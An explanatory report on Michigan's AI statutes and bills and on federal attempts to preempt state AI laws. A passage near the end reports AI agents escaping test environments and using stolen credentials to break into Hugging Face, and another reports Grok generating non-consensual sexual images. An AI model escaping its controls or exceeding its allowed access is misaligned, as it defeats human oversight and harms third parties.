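# Michigan and the federal effort to override state AI laws

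## How federal law can override state law, and which AI laws Michigan has

Michigan has a few laws on artificial intelligence, all narrow. Acts from 2023 deal with AI-generated material in election campaigns, and a 2025 act deals with sexual deepfakes (deepfakes are AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely show a real person saying or doing something). A far more ambitious bill, HB 4668, is before the state House and would place safety duties on the companies that build the largest AI models.

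Since May 2025, members of Congress and the White House have tried several times to stop states from enforcing AI laws. The attempts include a proposed ten-year ban on enforcement (the 2025 moratorium) and an executive order that President Trump issued on 11 December 2025 (the December 2025 order). If one of them succeeded, Michigan could become unable to enforce statutes already in force, and HB 4668 could become unenforceable before the Legislature voted on it. The likelihood depends a good deal on the legal method, because Congress has powers over state statutes that a president lacks.

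### Preemption

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land. Preemption occurs when a valid federal law displaces a state law. The state law stays on the books, but courts will not enforce it while the federal law preempts it.

Congress can override state law by saying so in a statute, which is called express preemption. For example, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Disputes over a clause like this are mostly about its wording. A law on how a company must test its models plainly targets development. It is much less clear that the clause would cover a law that punishes someone for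 spreading a fake video of a candidate, though people would also call that an "AI law".

The Constitution limits how Congress can write a preemption clause. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order state legislatures to pass or not to pass laws. A preemption clause must regulate private parties, for instance by giving companies a right to operate free of certain state requirements. A draft that sets federal duties for AI developers and overrides state duties on the same subject fits this requirement fairly well.

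Conflict preemption needs no express clause. It applies when a person cannot obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. If Congress required AI developers to keep certain test results secret and Michigan required them to publish the same results, the federal requirement would override Michigan's. HB 4668 would reduce that conflict by letting developers redact published documents to comply with other law or to protect national security. Courts also recognise field preemption, which applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it has left the states no room to legislate. The standard example is the registration of foreign nationals, from *Arizona v. United States* (2012), and Congress has not regulated AI in that way.

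An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and Article VI does not list it as part of the supreme law of the land. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills by executive order, the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) that a president's power to act must come from a statute or the Constitution. An order declaring Michigan's deepfake laws void would therefore not bind a Michigan court.

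An order can still direct the Justice Department to sue states, as the December 2025 order does, or direct an agency to write a regulation. Federal regulations can preempt state law, but only where Congress has given the agency power over the subject. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Court refused to let the federal communications regulator override state rules on telephone companies' accounts because Congress had left that matter to the states. The Justice Department can also sue without relying on preemption, by arguing that a state law burdens interstate commerce or violates free speech. Whatever the argument, the state law remains enforceable until a judge blocks it.

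### Conditions on federal money

Congress can also attach conditions to the money it offers states. These conditions do not override state law, because a state can keep its law by refusing the money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court asked whether the condition was clear and whether it related to the purpose of the spending. It has also held that Congress cannot use such conditions to compel states. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it found that a threat to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money, which made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget, left the states no real choice.

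The money at issue in the AI dispute comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund Congress created in 2021 to bring high-speed internet to places that lack it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, allotted Michigan about $1.559 billion in June 2023. This is roughly 2 percent of one year's state budget, though the state would spend it over several years. The pressure is greater than in the highway case, where the sum was under half a percent of South Dakota's budget, but well below the Medicaid threat. A state that went to court would probably do better to argue that its AI laws have little to do with laying cable, or that Congress never authorised the condition.

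### The election deepfake acts of 2023

Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat, approved Michigan's election acts on 30 November 2023, and they took effect on 13 February 2024, in time for that year's presidential election. One requires labels on paid advertisements, and another makes certain deceptive deepfakes a crime.

The labelling rule is Public Act 263, which began as the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 5141* (2023). It covers any paid advertisement about a candidate, an election or a ballot question that contains images, audio or video made "in whole or substantially" with AI. Under the resulting section of the *Michigan Campaign Finance Act*, whoever creates or first publishes such an advertisement must state clearly that AI generated it. In a video with sound, the notice must stay on screen for at least four seconds, in letters at least as large as most of the other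 text, and must also be spoken for at least three seconds.

A first violation carries a civil fine of up to $250 and later ones up to $1,000 each, and every unlabelled advertisement counts as a separate violation. The law exempts satire and parody, broadcasters paid to air an advertisement, and news sites and periodicals that have a written policy requiring the label. The duty to label applies all year, whether or not the advertisement deceives anyone. A campaign that used AI to draw a harmless background would still have to include the label if the image were substantially AI-made.

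Public Act 265 is harder to break and carries heavier penalties. It adds a section to the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law* on "materially deceptive media", meaning AI-produced images, audio or video that falsely show a person's speech or conduct and that a reasonable viewer or listener would take for real. Distributing such material is an offence only if all of these conditions hold:

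- the distributor knows that it misrepresents the person shown;
- the distribution falls within 90 days before an election;
- the distributor intends to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and is reasonably likely to do so;
- the distributor intends to change votes by making people believe that the events shown really happened, and is reasonably likely to do so.

The ban does not apply to material with a disclaimer. The disclaimer must state that the material "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows speech or conduct that did not occur. In a video, it must remain visible throughout, and anyone who made the fake by editing an existing recording must also cite the original.

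A first offence is a misdemeanor, punishable by up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $500, or both. A repeat within five years of a conviction is a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $1,000. A court can also issue a permanent injunction at the request of the attorney general, the person depicted, a candidate whom the material has injured or is likely to injure, or any organisation that represents the interests of voters likely to be deceived. Whoever asks must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the material was false. They cannot seek a preliminary injunction, a quick order that holds matters in place while a case is pending. With a window of only 90 days, a court could easily reach its decision after the votes are in. The criminal penalty and the ease of avoiding liability with a disclaimer probably influence what campaigns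 publish more than the right to sue does.

Public Act 264, the subject of MichiganVotes' *2023 House Bill 5143 / Public Act 264* (2023), defines artificial intelligence for the criminal offence in Public Act 265. The final clause of the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 5144* (2023), the bill that became Act 265, allowed it to take effect only if the definition also became law. The House passed the bill by 60 votes to 50, according to MichiganVotes' *2023 House Bill 5144 / Public Act 265* (2023).

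### The Protection from Intimate Deep Fakes Act

Lawmakers disagreed far less about sexual deepfakes. HB 4047, by Republican Matthew Bierlein, and HB 4048, by Democrat Penelope Tsernoglou, passed the House 104–1 in April 2025. The Senate then changed HB 4047, and the House accepted the new version 97–5 on 19 August, according to the vote record in Plural Policy's *HB 4047* (2025). Whitmer signed both bills on 26 August, and HB 4047 became Public Act 11 and took effect that day. HB 4048 became Public Act 12, which amends the state's sentencing guidelines to match, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4048 / Public Act 12* (2025).

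The act creates a crime and gives victims a civil claim. A person shown in a sexual or intimate setting in a deepfake can sue over its creation or distribution and file confidentially, according to News From The States' *Whitmer approves ban on non-consensual deep fake pornography* (2025). Courts can issue restraining orders and permanent injunctions.

The crime, as worded in Counsel Stack's *Protection from Intimate Deep Fakes Act* (2025), is intentionally creating or disseminating a deepfake that realistically depicts an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows that person in a sexual act. The offender must have known, or reasonably should have known, that it would cause physical, emotional, reputational or economic harm. This is a lower standard than in the election law, which requires the prosecutor to prove actual knowledge and an intent to deceive voters. A person who makes such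 an image can commit the offence without showing it to anyone. A first offence carries up to a year in jail, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Gov. Whitmer signs bills that criminalize sexually explicit deepfakes* (2025).

### HB 4668 and HB 4667

The deepfake acts apply mainly to people who use AI to make or spread particular content, while HB 4668 would regulate the companies that build the underlying systems. Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican from Springport who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, introduced the bill on 24 June 2025 as the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act.

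The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) places its duties on any "large developer" of foundation models, the general-purpose systems that underlie products such as chatbots. A company qualifies if it has built at least one model using $5 million or more of computing power, and if the models it built in the previous 12 months used at least $100 million of computing power in total. Both figures count only computing power, valued at market cloud prices. In practice the $100 million test decides nearly every case, because a company could pass it and fail the other only by building more than twenty small models. The definition does not depend on where the company has its offices.

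The whole bill depends on the term "critical risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack, or from conduct by the model itself, with little human involvement, that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If someone other than the developer inflicts the harm, it counts only if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely.

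The damage figure in the bill is $1 billion, and a court would apply that figure, but two published accounts give lower ones. Anna Liz Nichols, who covered a committee hearing for the news site Michigan Advance, reported it as $100 million. The legislature's analysts put it at $1 million in the House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025).

A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have to explain how the company tests for critical risks, including the possibility that a model escapes the company's control, what level of risk it considers intolerable, how it protects its models from theft, and what it will do if a risk materialises. Every 90 days, the company would have to publish a report on its risk assessments, including those for models it has built but not released. Each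 year, it would also have to hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its protocol, and publish the result.

The bill sets no safety standard. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and the auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, so a developer that followed a weak protocol could comply. The state would gain a public record and a way to punish false statements and broken commitments. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation of the publication or audit rules, and could ask a court to stop activities that present an imminent critical risk.

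The bill would also bar a large developer from firing or punishing employees, including contractors and some unpaid advisers, for reporting a critical risk to federal or state authorities. The developer would have to run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. These protections are fairly weak because the fine for retaliation is at most $500, and employees must sue within 90 days and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they were about to make a protected report. The more serious deterrent would be a court award to the employee, which could include back pay and reinstatement.

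As Nichols described the companion bill, HB 4667, anyone who develops, possesses or uses an AI system intending to commit a crime with it would face a mandatory eight-year felony. Creating or distributing a system for someone else's criminal use would carry a mandatory four years. Lightner's example was a scammer who clones a granddaughter's voice to take money from her grandmother. Prosecutors can already charge that scam as fraud, and the bill would add a penalty for using AI, much as Michigan adds one for carrying a gun during a felony.

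At the hearing, Andrew Doris of the advocacy group Secure AI Project told legislators that the largest companies already follow safety protocols voluntarily. Doris wanted a legal duty because competition might lead them to cut corners, and urged Michigan not to wait for slow-moving federal rules. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Midland, takes the opposite view in *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy-handed and punitive regulatory approach*. It predicts that the two bills would drive AI development out of Michigan, probably to Asia. That forecast is doubtful for HB 4668, because a company that left the state would still meet the definition of a large developer, and very few companies anywhere spend $100 million a year on computing for their models. The center's objection to mandatory prison terms in HB 4667 does not depend on the forecast.

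HB 4668 has moved between committees without coming to a vote of the full House. In September 2025 the Judiciary Committee voted 10–0, with members of both parties in favour, to send it to the Committee on Communications and Technology, according to the Michigan House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025) for 11 September. The committee did not recommend that the House pass HB 4668, though it did recommend passing another bill it reported the same day, so the vote shows little more than a willingness to keep the bill moving.

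A week later, on 18 September, the House moved HB 4668 from the Communications and Technology committee to Regulatory Reform on a motion by Representative Bryan Posthumus. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* for that day shows that twelve other bills were handled the same way, including bills on social media accounts for minors and a state bullion depository, so the AI bill does not appear to have been singled out. LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025) shows that the House returned it to Communications and Technology on 19 March 2026. LegiPlex's *Michigan House Bill HB4538* shows that a landlord-and-tenant bill from the September group went back the same day, so this move also looks routine.

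LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* still listed the March referral as the bill's latest recorded action in June 2026. To become law, HB 4668 would have to pass the Republican-led House and the Democratic-led Senate before the two-year session closes at the end of December 2026. Otherwise it lapses, and a legislator would have to reintroduce it in 2027.

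## Proposals in Congress to block state AI laws, and Michigan's response

The US House had already passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws like HB 4668 when Representative Lightner introduced the bill in June 2025. The Senate removed the ban a week later. House leaders tried to revive it in a defense bill that November. The White House asked Congress for a federal override in March 2026, and two members of Congress drafted a three-year version that June. Congress has not enacted any of these proposals.

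The case for these proposals is that AI companies offer the same models nationwide, so if each state sets its own rules, a company must either track fifty sets of rules or follow the strictest everywhere. Following the strictest lets one state's legislature set policy for the rest. The Trump administration argues that differing state rules would stifle innovation, according to NIADA, a trade association of used-car dealers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have also called for national standards (Insurance Journal, 2025).

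This argument is strongest against bills like HB 4668, because a developer cannot easily train a separate model for Michigan. It is weaker against the deepfake acts, because people who make or publish fakes already have to follow each state's laws on fraud and defamation. The argument also supports having a national rule, which the first proposal did not contain.

### The House moratorium

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ban on 14 May 2025. According to NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to Congress from consumer and civil rights groups, the ban was section 43201(c) of the committee's part of the budget reconciliation bill, a tax and spending package that the Senate could pass by simple majority. It would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing laws regulating "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence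 systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years (quoted in MacKenzie, *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*). The term "automated decision systems" covered much older software, such as programs that score loan applications.

Exceptions would have let states enforce laws whose main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy, such as by speeding up permits, and general laws that treated AI like any comparable technology. A fraud statute, for example, would still have applied to a scammer using a cloned voice. Before the floor vote, House leaders added an exception for any provision that carries a criminal penalty. This mattered in Michigan because its deepfake acts rely partly on criminal penalties.

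The House passed the whole bill on the morning of 22 May by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting present. Every yes vote came from a Republican, as House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025) shows; it files the vote under the previous day because the session ran overnight. Michigan's members also divided by party, according to CBS News' *Here's how Michigan's congressional leaders voted on Trump's budget bill*:

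| Vote | Michigan members |
|---|---|
| Yes (7 Republicans) | Tom Barrett, Jack Bergman, Bill Huizenga, John James, Lisa McClain, John Moolenaar, Tim Walberg |
| No (6 Democrats) | Debbie Dingell, Kristen McDonald Rivet, Hillary Scholten, Haley Stevens, Shri Thanedar, Rashida Tlaib |

These votes are weak evidence of what the members thought about AI. CBS News published statements from eight of the thirteen, and none mentioned AI. The Republicans wrote about taxes and the border, and the Democrats wrote about cuts to Medicaid and food assistance. Moolenaar singled out a provision to keep tax money from Gotion, a Chinese-owned battery company with plans for a Michigan plant.

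### The Senate version and the 99–1 vote

Under the Senate's Byrd rule, senators can object to any part of a reconciliation bill that has no real effect on the budget, and a bare ban on state laws was clearly open to that objection. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Republican Ted Cruz of Texas, published a version that made the ban a condition of BEAD broadband grants. States that wanted the money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

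On 12 June, Dingell and Scholten joined 25 other House Democrats in urging Senate leaders to drop this version. They argued that it would force states to choose between extending internet access and protecting residents, would let the administration take back money it had already awarded, and still broke the Byrd rule.

Later drafts attached the condition to $500 million in new money, though Democrats argued that the wording still put the original grants at risk. If the Commerce Department had divided the new money in the same proportions as the original grants, Michigan's share would have been about $18 million, compared with its original grant of $1.559 billion. The state could have refused the smaller amount fairly easily.

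At the end of June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who had opposed the ban. The revised ban would have lasted five years and applied to states that wanted a share of the half-billion dollars, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. It would have spared some state laws protecting children or people's likenesses, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a standard that left much for courts to interpret.

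Blackburn abandoned the deal on 30 June. The senator said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*, and added that Congress should pass its own online safety and privacy laws before blocking state ones. Blackburn then offered an amendment with Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey to delete the ban, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

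The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 early on 1 July, in record vote 363, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the ban, so Michigan's senators, Democrats Gary Peters and Elissa Slotkin, both voted to remove it.

The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban. Cruz voted to delete it after promoting it for weeks, and once the compromise had failed, its supporters had little to gain by voting for a text that was certain to lose. According to Inside Privacy, the Senate then passed the bill 51–50, the House accepted the Senate's version 218–214 on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day. Michigan's representatives never had to vote on the AI ban by itself.

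### Letters from Nessel and Michigan legislators in 2025

On 16 May, two days after the House committee approved the ban, Michigan's Democratic attorney general, Dana Nessel, joined other state and territorial attorneys general in a letter asking congressional leaders to reject it. They objected to the ban's breadth and to the lack of any federal rules to replace the state laws it would suspend. In the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Joins Coalition Opposing Moratorium to Prohibit State AI Regulations* (2025), Nessel called it "irresponsible and dangerous" to take the power to regulate AI from the states while no federal protections existed.

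That release lists 39 signers, but the correct number is 40, as most other accounts report. The release omits South Carolina, whose attorney general also signed. Attorneys general from both parties signed, including Republicans from states such as Ohio, Tennessee and Utah.

Nessel's office cited Michigan's restrictions on AI in political campaigns and the two sexual deepfake bills, which were not yet law, as examples of what the state stood to lose.

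The attorneys general were right that the moratorium offered no replacement. The section containing it gave the Commerce Department money to modernise federal computer systems with AI and placed no duties on AI companies. The attorneys general somewhat overstated the danger when they warned that Americans would be left without vital protections, because general laws on fraud and discrimination would have stayed in force. Three days after the letter, Trump also signed the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images, including deepfakes, without the subject's consent.

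In early June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent) sent Congress a letter opposing the ban. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that advocates for AI regulation, publicised the letter. MacKenzie reported that the group's president, Brad Carson, was open to debating whether to override a targeted set of state laws if Congress also passed a federal framework.

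The sponsors of Michigan's sexual deepfake bills, Republican Matthew Bierlein and Democrat Penelope Tsernoglou, wrote to the state's members of Congress asking them to "reject any provision that preempts any form of state and local AI legislation", both in that year's reconciliation bill and afterwards. They cited AI scams aimed at older people, online threats to the young and AI's effects on workers. Bierlein also complained that the ban lacked clear limits and asked the delegation to explain what it would cover.

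The date of this letter is unclear. The release from Michigan House Democrats (2025) is dated 7 July, three days after the reconciliation bill became law, but describes continuing talks about putting the moratorium back into the bill. Tsernoglou praises the Senate in the release for removing the ban, so those comments came after the 1 July vote. The letter probably dates from before 3 July, when the House cleared the final bill, because it includes a request that Congress keep preemption out of that package. Only the request about future bills was still relevant when the release appeared.

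### The defense bill

The next attempt came in November 2025, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Its regular passage makes it attractive to members whose proposals would struggle as separate bills. On 18 November, Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in a social media post and warned that China would otherwise catch up with the United States, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

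A week later, 36 attorneys general, including Nessel, asked congressional leaders to reject any such ban. The attorneys general of New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah, two Republicans and two Democrats, led the effort, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (2025), which sent the letter. The signers argued that states can respond to new dangers faster than Congress, and cited recent harms such as scams and chatbots' inappropriate conversations with children. They asked Congress to work with them on federal rules.

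Nessel made much the same argument as in May, but the Michigan laws at stake now also included the sexual deepfake act that Governor Whitmer had signed in August, as The Alpena News' *Nessel pushes back on potential state AI law ban* reported. Nessel accepted that AI has benefits and argued that "every possible avenue should remain open to shield people from its harms".

State legislators from 43 states sent another letter, according to MacKenzie in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. Opponents in the US House also wrote to their leaders, in a letter published by Matsui (2025), a California Democrat. They cited a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of adults, including 79 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. The survey is good evidence that people want AI rules, but not that they want states to write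 them, since someone who favoured a single federal standard could have given the same answer.

House leaders dropped the proposed ban in early December without introducing a text, so it is unknown whether they would have paired it with federal duties for AI companies. Nessel's broader point, that Congress had passed no comprehensive protections of its own, was true at the time. Trump turned to executive power instead and signed the December 2025 order within days.

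### The White House framework and the Great American AI Act

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework recommending that Congress stop states from enforcing their own safety and discrimination rules for AI. Technology companies and investors praised it, while lawmakers in states with the strictest AI laws criticised it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Those laws include California's and New York's safety requirements for developers, the closest existing counterparts to HB 4668.

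Besides preempting state AI laws, the framework recommended federal protections for children who use AI and would have let states keep their general laws against fraud and similar harms. But it advised Congress not to create a new AI regulator, and the largest developers would have lost their state safety duties without taking on comparable federal ones. The complaint that preemption offers nothing in return therefore still applied to those duties, which HB 4668 covers.

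The Great American AI Act followed in early June as a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Trahan had signed the June 2025 letter against the BEAD condition alongside Dingell and Scholten. The draft's three-year limit and focus on model development made it a much smaller proposal than the original moratorium, which would also have covered the use of AI.

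On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the preemption clause. They comprised 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to the Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, carries the names of six members of the Michigan House:

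- James DeSana, Republican
- Tom Kunse, Republican
- Laurie Pohutsky, Democrat
- Carrie Rheingans, Democrat
- Penelope Tsernoglou, Democrat
- Jimmie Wilson Jr., Democrat

No Michigan state senator signed. Neither did Bierlein, Tsernoglou's partner on the 2025 letter, or Lightner, whose HB 4668 is the Michigan bill that most clearly regulates model development. Legislators miss or decline group letters for many reasons, so not signing is not evidence that they supported the draft.

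The first of the signers' two main arguments was that the clause was too broad. They thought "development" could cover state laws on training models with copyrighted works or child abuse material, on building systems that discriminate against workers or homebuyers, and on privacy. They also expected technology companies to use the clause in court against laws that its drafters never meant it to cover. This worry is reasonable because the phrase is short, and a company facing a costly state law would have a strong incentive to argue that the law affects how it builds its models.

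The signers' second argument was that the draft would override these laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". This is harder to accept as written, because Law360 described the draft as an attempt to set a federal regulatory standard, which the 2025 moratorium was not. The claim is more convincing for the signers' own examples, because a federal standard for AI model safety would do little to replace a state law on copyright or housing discrimination. Moore, the Massachusetts Democrat who led the letter with Ohio Republican Louis Blessing, made the point more carefully by asking for comprehensive federal protections to come first.

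### Nessel's request for federal regulation

By September 2026, Nessel was asking Congress to regulate AI as well as to leave state AI laws in place. She and 25 other attorneys general urged it to act immediately, after companies lost control of their own AI systems that summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a widely used library of open-source AI models. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that their agents had also reached the open internet and acted unlawfully, according to Nessel's office in *Attorney General Nessel calls on Congress to protect Americans* (The Alpena News, 2026).

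The attorneys general blamed the way companies train these agents. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for reaching a goal and penalises it for failing, which they said leads models to take reckless measures to finish a task. They set out five requirements for any federal law, listed in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026):

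- federal oversight of safety testing and standards, led by experts;
- government-led responses to AI incidents, with public findings;
- safety decisions by experienced people who are free of pressure to maximise profit;
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence;
- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules.

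The last requirement would give Nessel's office more power than it has now. Michigan has no law on the safety of large AI models, as HB 4668 is still in committee, but such a federal statute would let the state's attorney general sue a developer.

The coalition was barely bipartisan, since Oklahoma was the only state on the list with a Republican attorney general. The Republican attorneys general of Ohio, Tennessee, Utah, Indiana and Louisiana had signed both 2025 letters but were not on this list. Opposing a federal ban on state laws had drawn far more Republican support than asking for federal regulation did.

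### The bills before Congress in December 2026

The most prominent federal bills since then are closer to what Nessel asked for. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI news site Transformer, describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so Michigan could still pass HB 4668 and enforce any part that went further than the federal rules.

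The three proposals otherwise differ a good deal. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from California Democrat Adam Schiff, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

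Bills that leave state protections in place avoid the objection in the earlier letters that Congress would remove those protections without replacing them. The FRONTIER Act shows why this difference matters, because a bill without binding standards that also blocked state safety laws could leave developers with fewer duties than before.

Supporters of a single national rule, by contrast, complain that under any of the three bills, a company would have to follow the federal requirements and then check whether California, New York or eventually Michigan required more. The bills also have very little time to pass. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, days after Michigan's own legislative session ends, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse.

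## The December 2025 executive order and the reaction in Michigan

President Trump could not cancel state AI laws by executive order, so in December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to sue states that had them, restrict those states' grants and look for ways to override the laws with federal rules. A year later, the Justice Department had backed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota. Neither lawsuit involved Michigan, and most of the other work he had ordered was late or unfinished.

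### The list of "onerous" state laws

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to list "onerous" state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Several parts of the order depend on this list. The order defines federal policy as keeping the United States dominant in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It does not define "onerous", which leaves the department a good deal of discretion.

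At a minimum, the list must include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The order mentions only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI-assisted decisions that disadvantage people because of traits such as race or sex.

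A law on the list would remain valid, but the state could lose access to some broadband money, and the Commerce Department could refer the law to the Justice Department for a lawsuit.

The Commerce Department missed its deadline for publishing a list of onerous state AI laws. It had still not published the list by about May 2026, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) by the law firm Jenner & Block, and does not appear to have done so since. Michigan therefore does not know whether the department considers any of the state's laws onerous.

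### The AI Litigation Task Force

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up the AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the federal policy. The task force needs a legal ground beyond the policy itself, and the order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. LawAI, a legal research group, reads the order as also allowing any other legal basis the Justice Department can find.

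The two suggested grounds are fairly weak. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that the federal government could override state AI laws because it has power over interstate commerce. But the Constitution gives that power to Congress, and states can pass laws that affect business elsewhere. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge cited a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld California's pork rules even though they affected farmers in other states, according to the NPR report *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (Michigan Public, 2025). The other ground requires a federal regulation that conflicts with the state law, and few federal regulations dealt with AI when Trump signed the order.

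In Colorado, the department used a third ground, the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026 over a law covering AI used in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. The law required companies to guard against discrimination and make certain disclosures. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the suit, objecting that the law would make companies prevent even unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex, while exempting algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

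The Justice Department's intervention in xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law appeared to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Axios's *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department did not immediately answer when asked whether the case was part of the work begun under the order.

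Jenner & Block reported that Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it. By July the state had repealed the original rules (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*), and their replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but it was probably not the only cause, because Proskauer noted that efforts to amend and delay the law were already under way. The court may now never decide whether the original law was constitutional.

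The Minnesota case is closer to Michigan's concerns because it involves sexual deepfakes. In May 2026 Minnesota banned AI "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images of real people. xAI sued on 29 July, but a judge denied its request to block the law, which took effect on 1 August. Later that month, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets it comment on a case without becoming a party. The filing cited the December 2025 order, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

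The department mainly complained that Minnesota's definition of an "intimate part" is broader than the equivalent federal one. It said the state law would cover an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. That example may show that the law is too broad, but not that federal law preempts it, since states can usually protect people more widely than Congress has. The department also warned that excessive state rules could harm national security.

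The next day, Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, asked the court to dismiss xAI's suit. He noted that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of people without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children.

In both cases xAI sued first, so the Justice Department has tested the order by supporting a company's lawsuit rather than filing its own. A second Justice Department task force, announced in November 2026, instead coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

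### Broadband money and other grants

The order also directed the Commerce Department to make states with listed laws ineligible for part of their BEAD broadband money. The restriction covers "non-deployment" funds, which are left over after a state has paid to build its networks. States hope to spend these funds on things like mapping coverage and helping people afford or use the internet. Nationally, they total about $21 billion, or half of the program's money. If Michigan's leftover share matched the national proportion, roughly $770 million of its grant would be at stake, but the actual figure depends on what its networks cost.

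The order applies this restriction only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which could be an important limit. The statute that created BEAD lists permitted uses for the money and lets the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) approve others that serve the program's goals. The power to decide how states may spend broadband money does not obviously extend to deciding which AI laws they may have.

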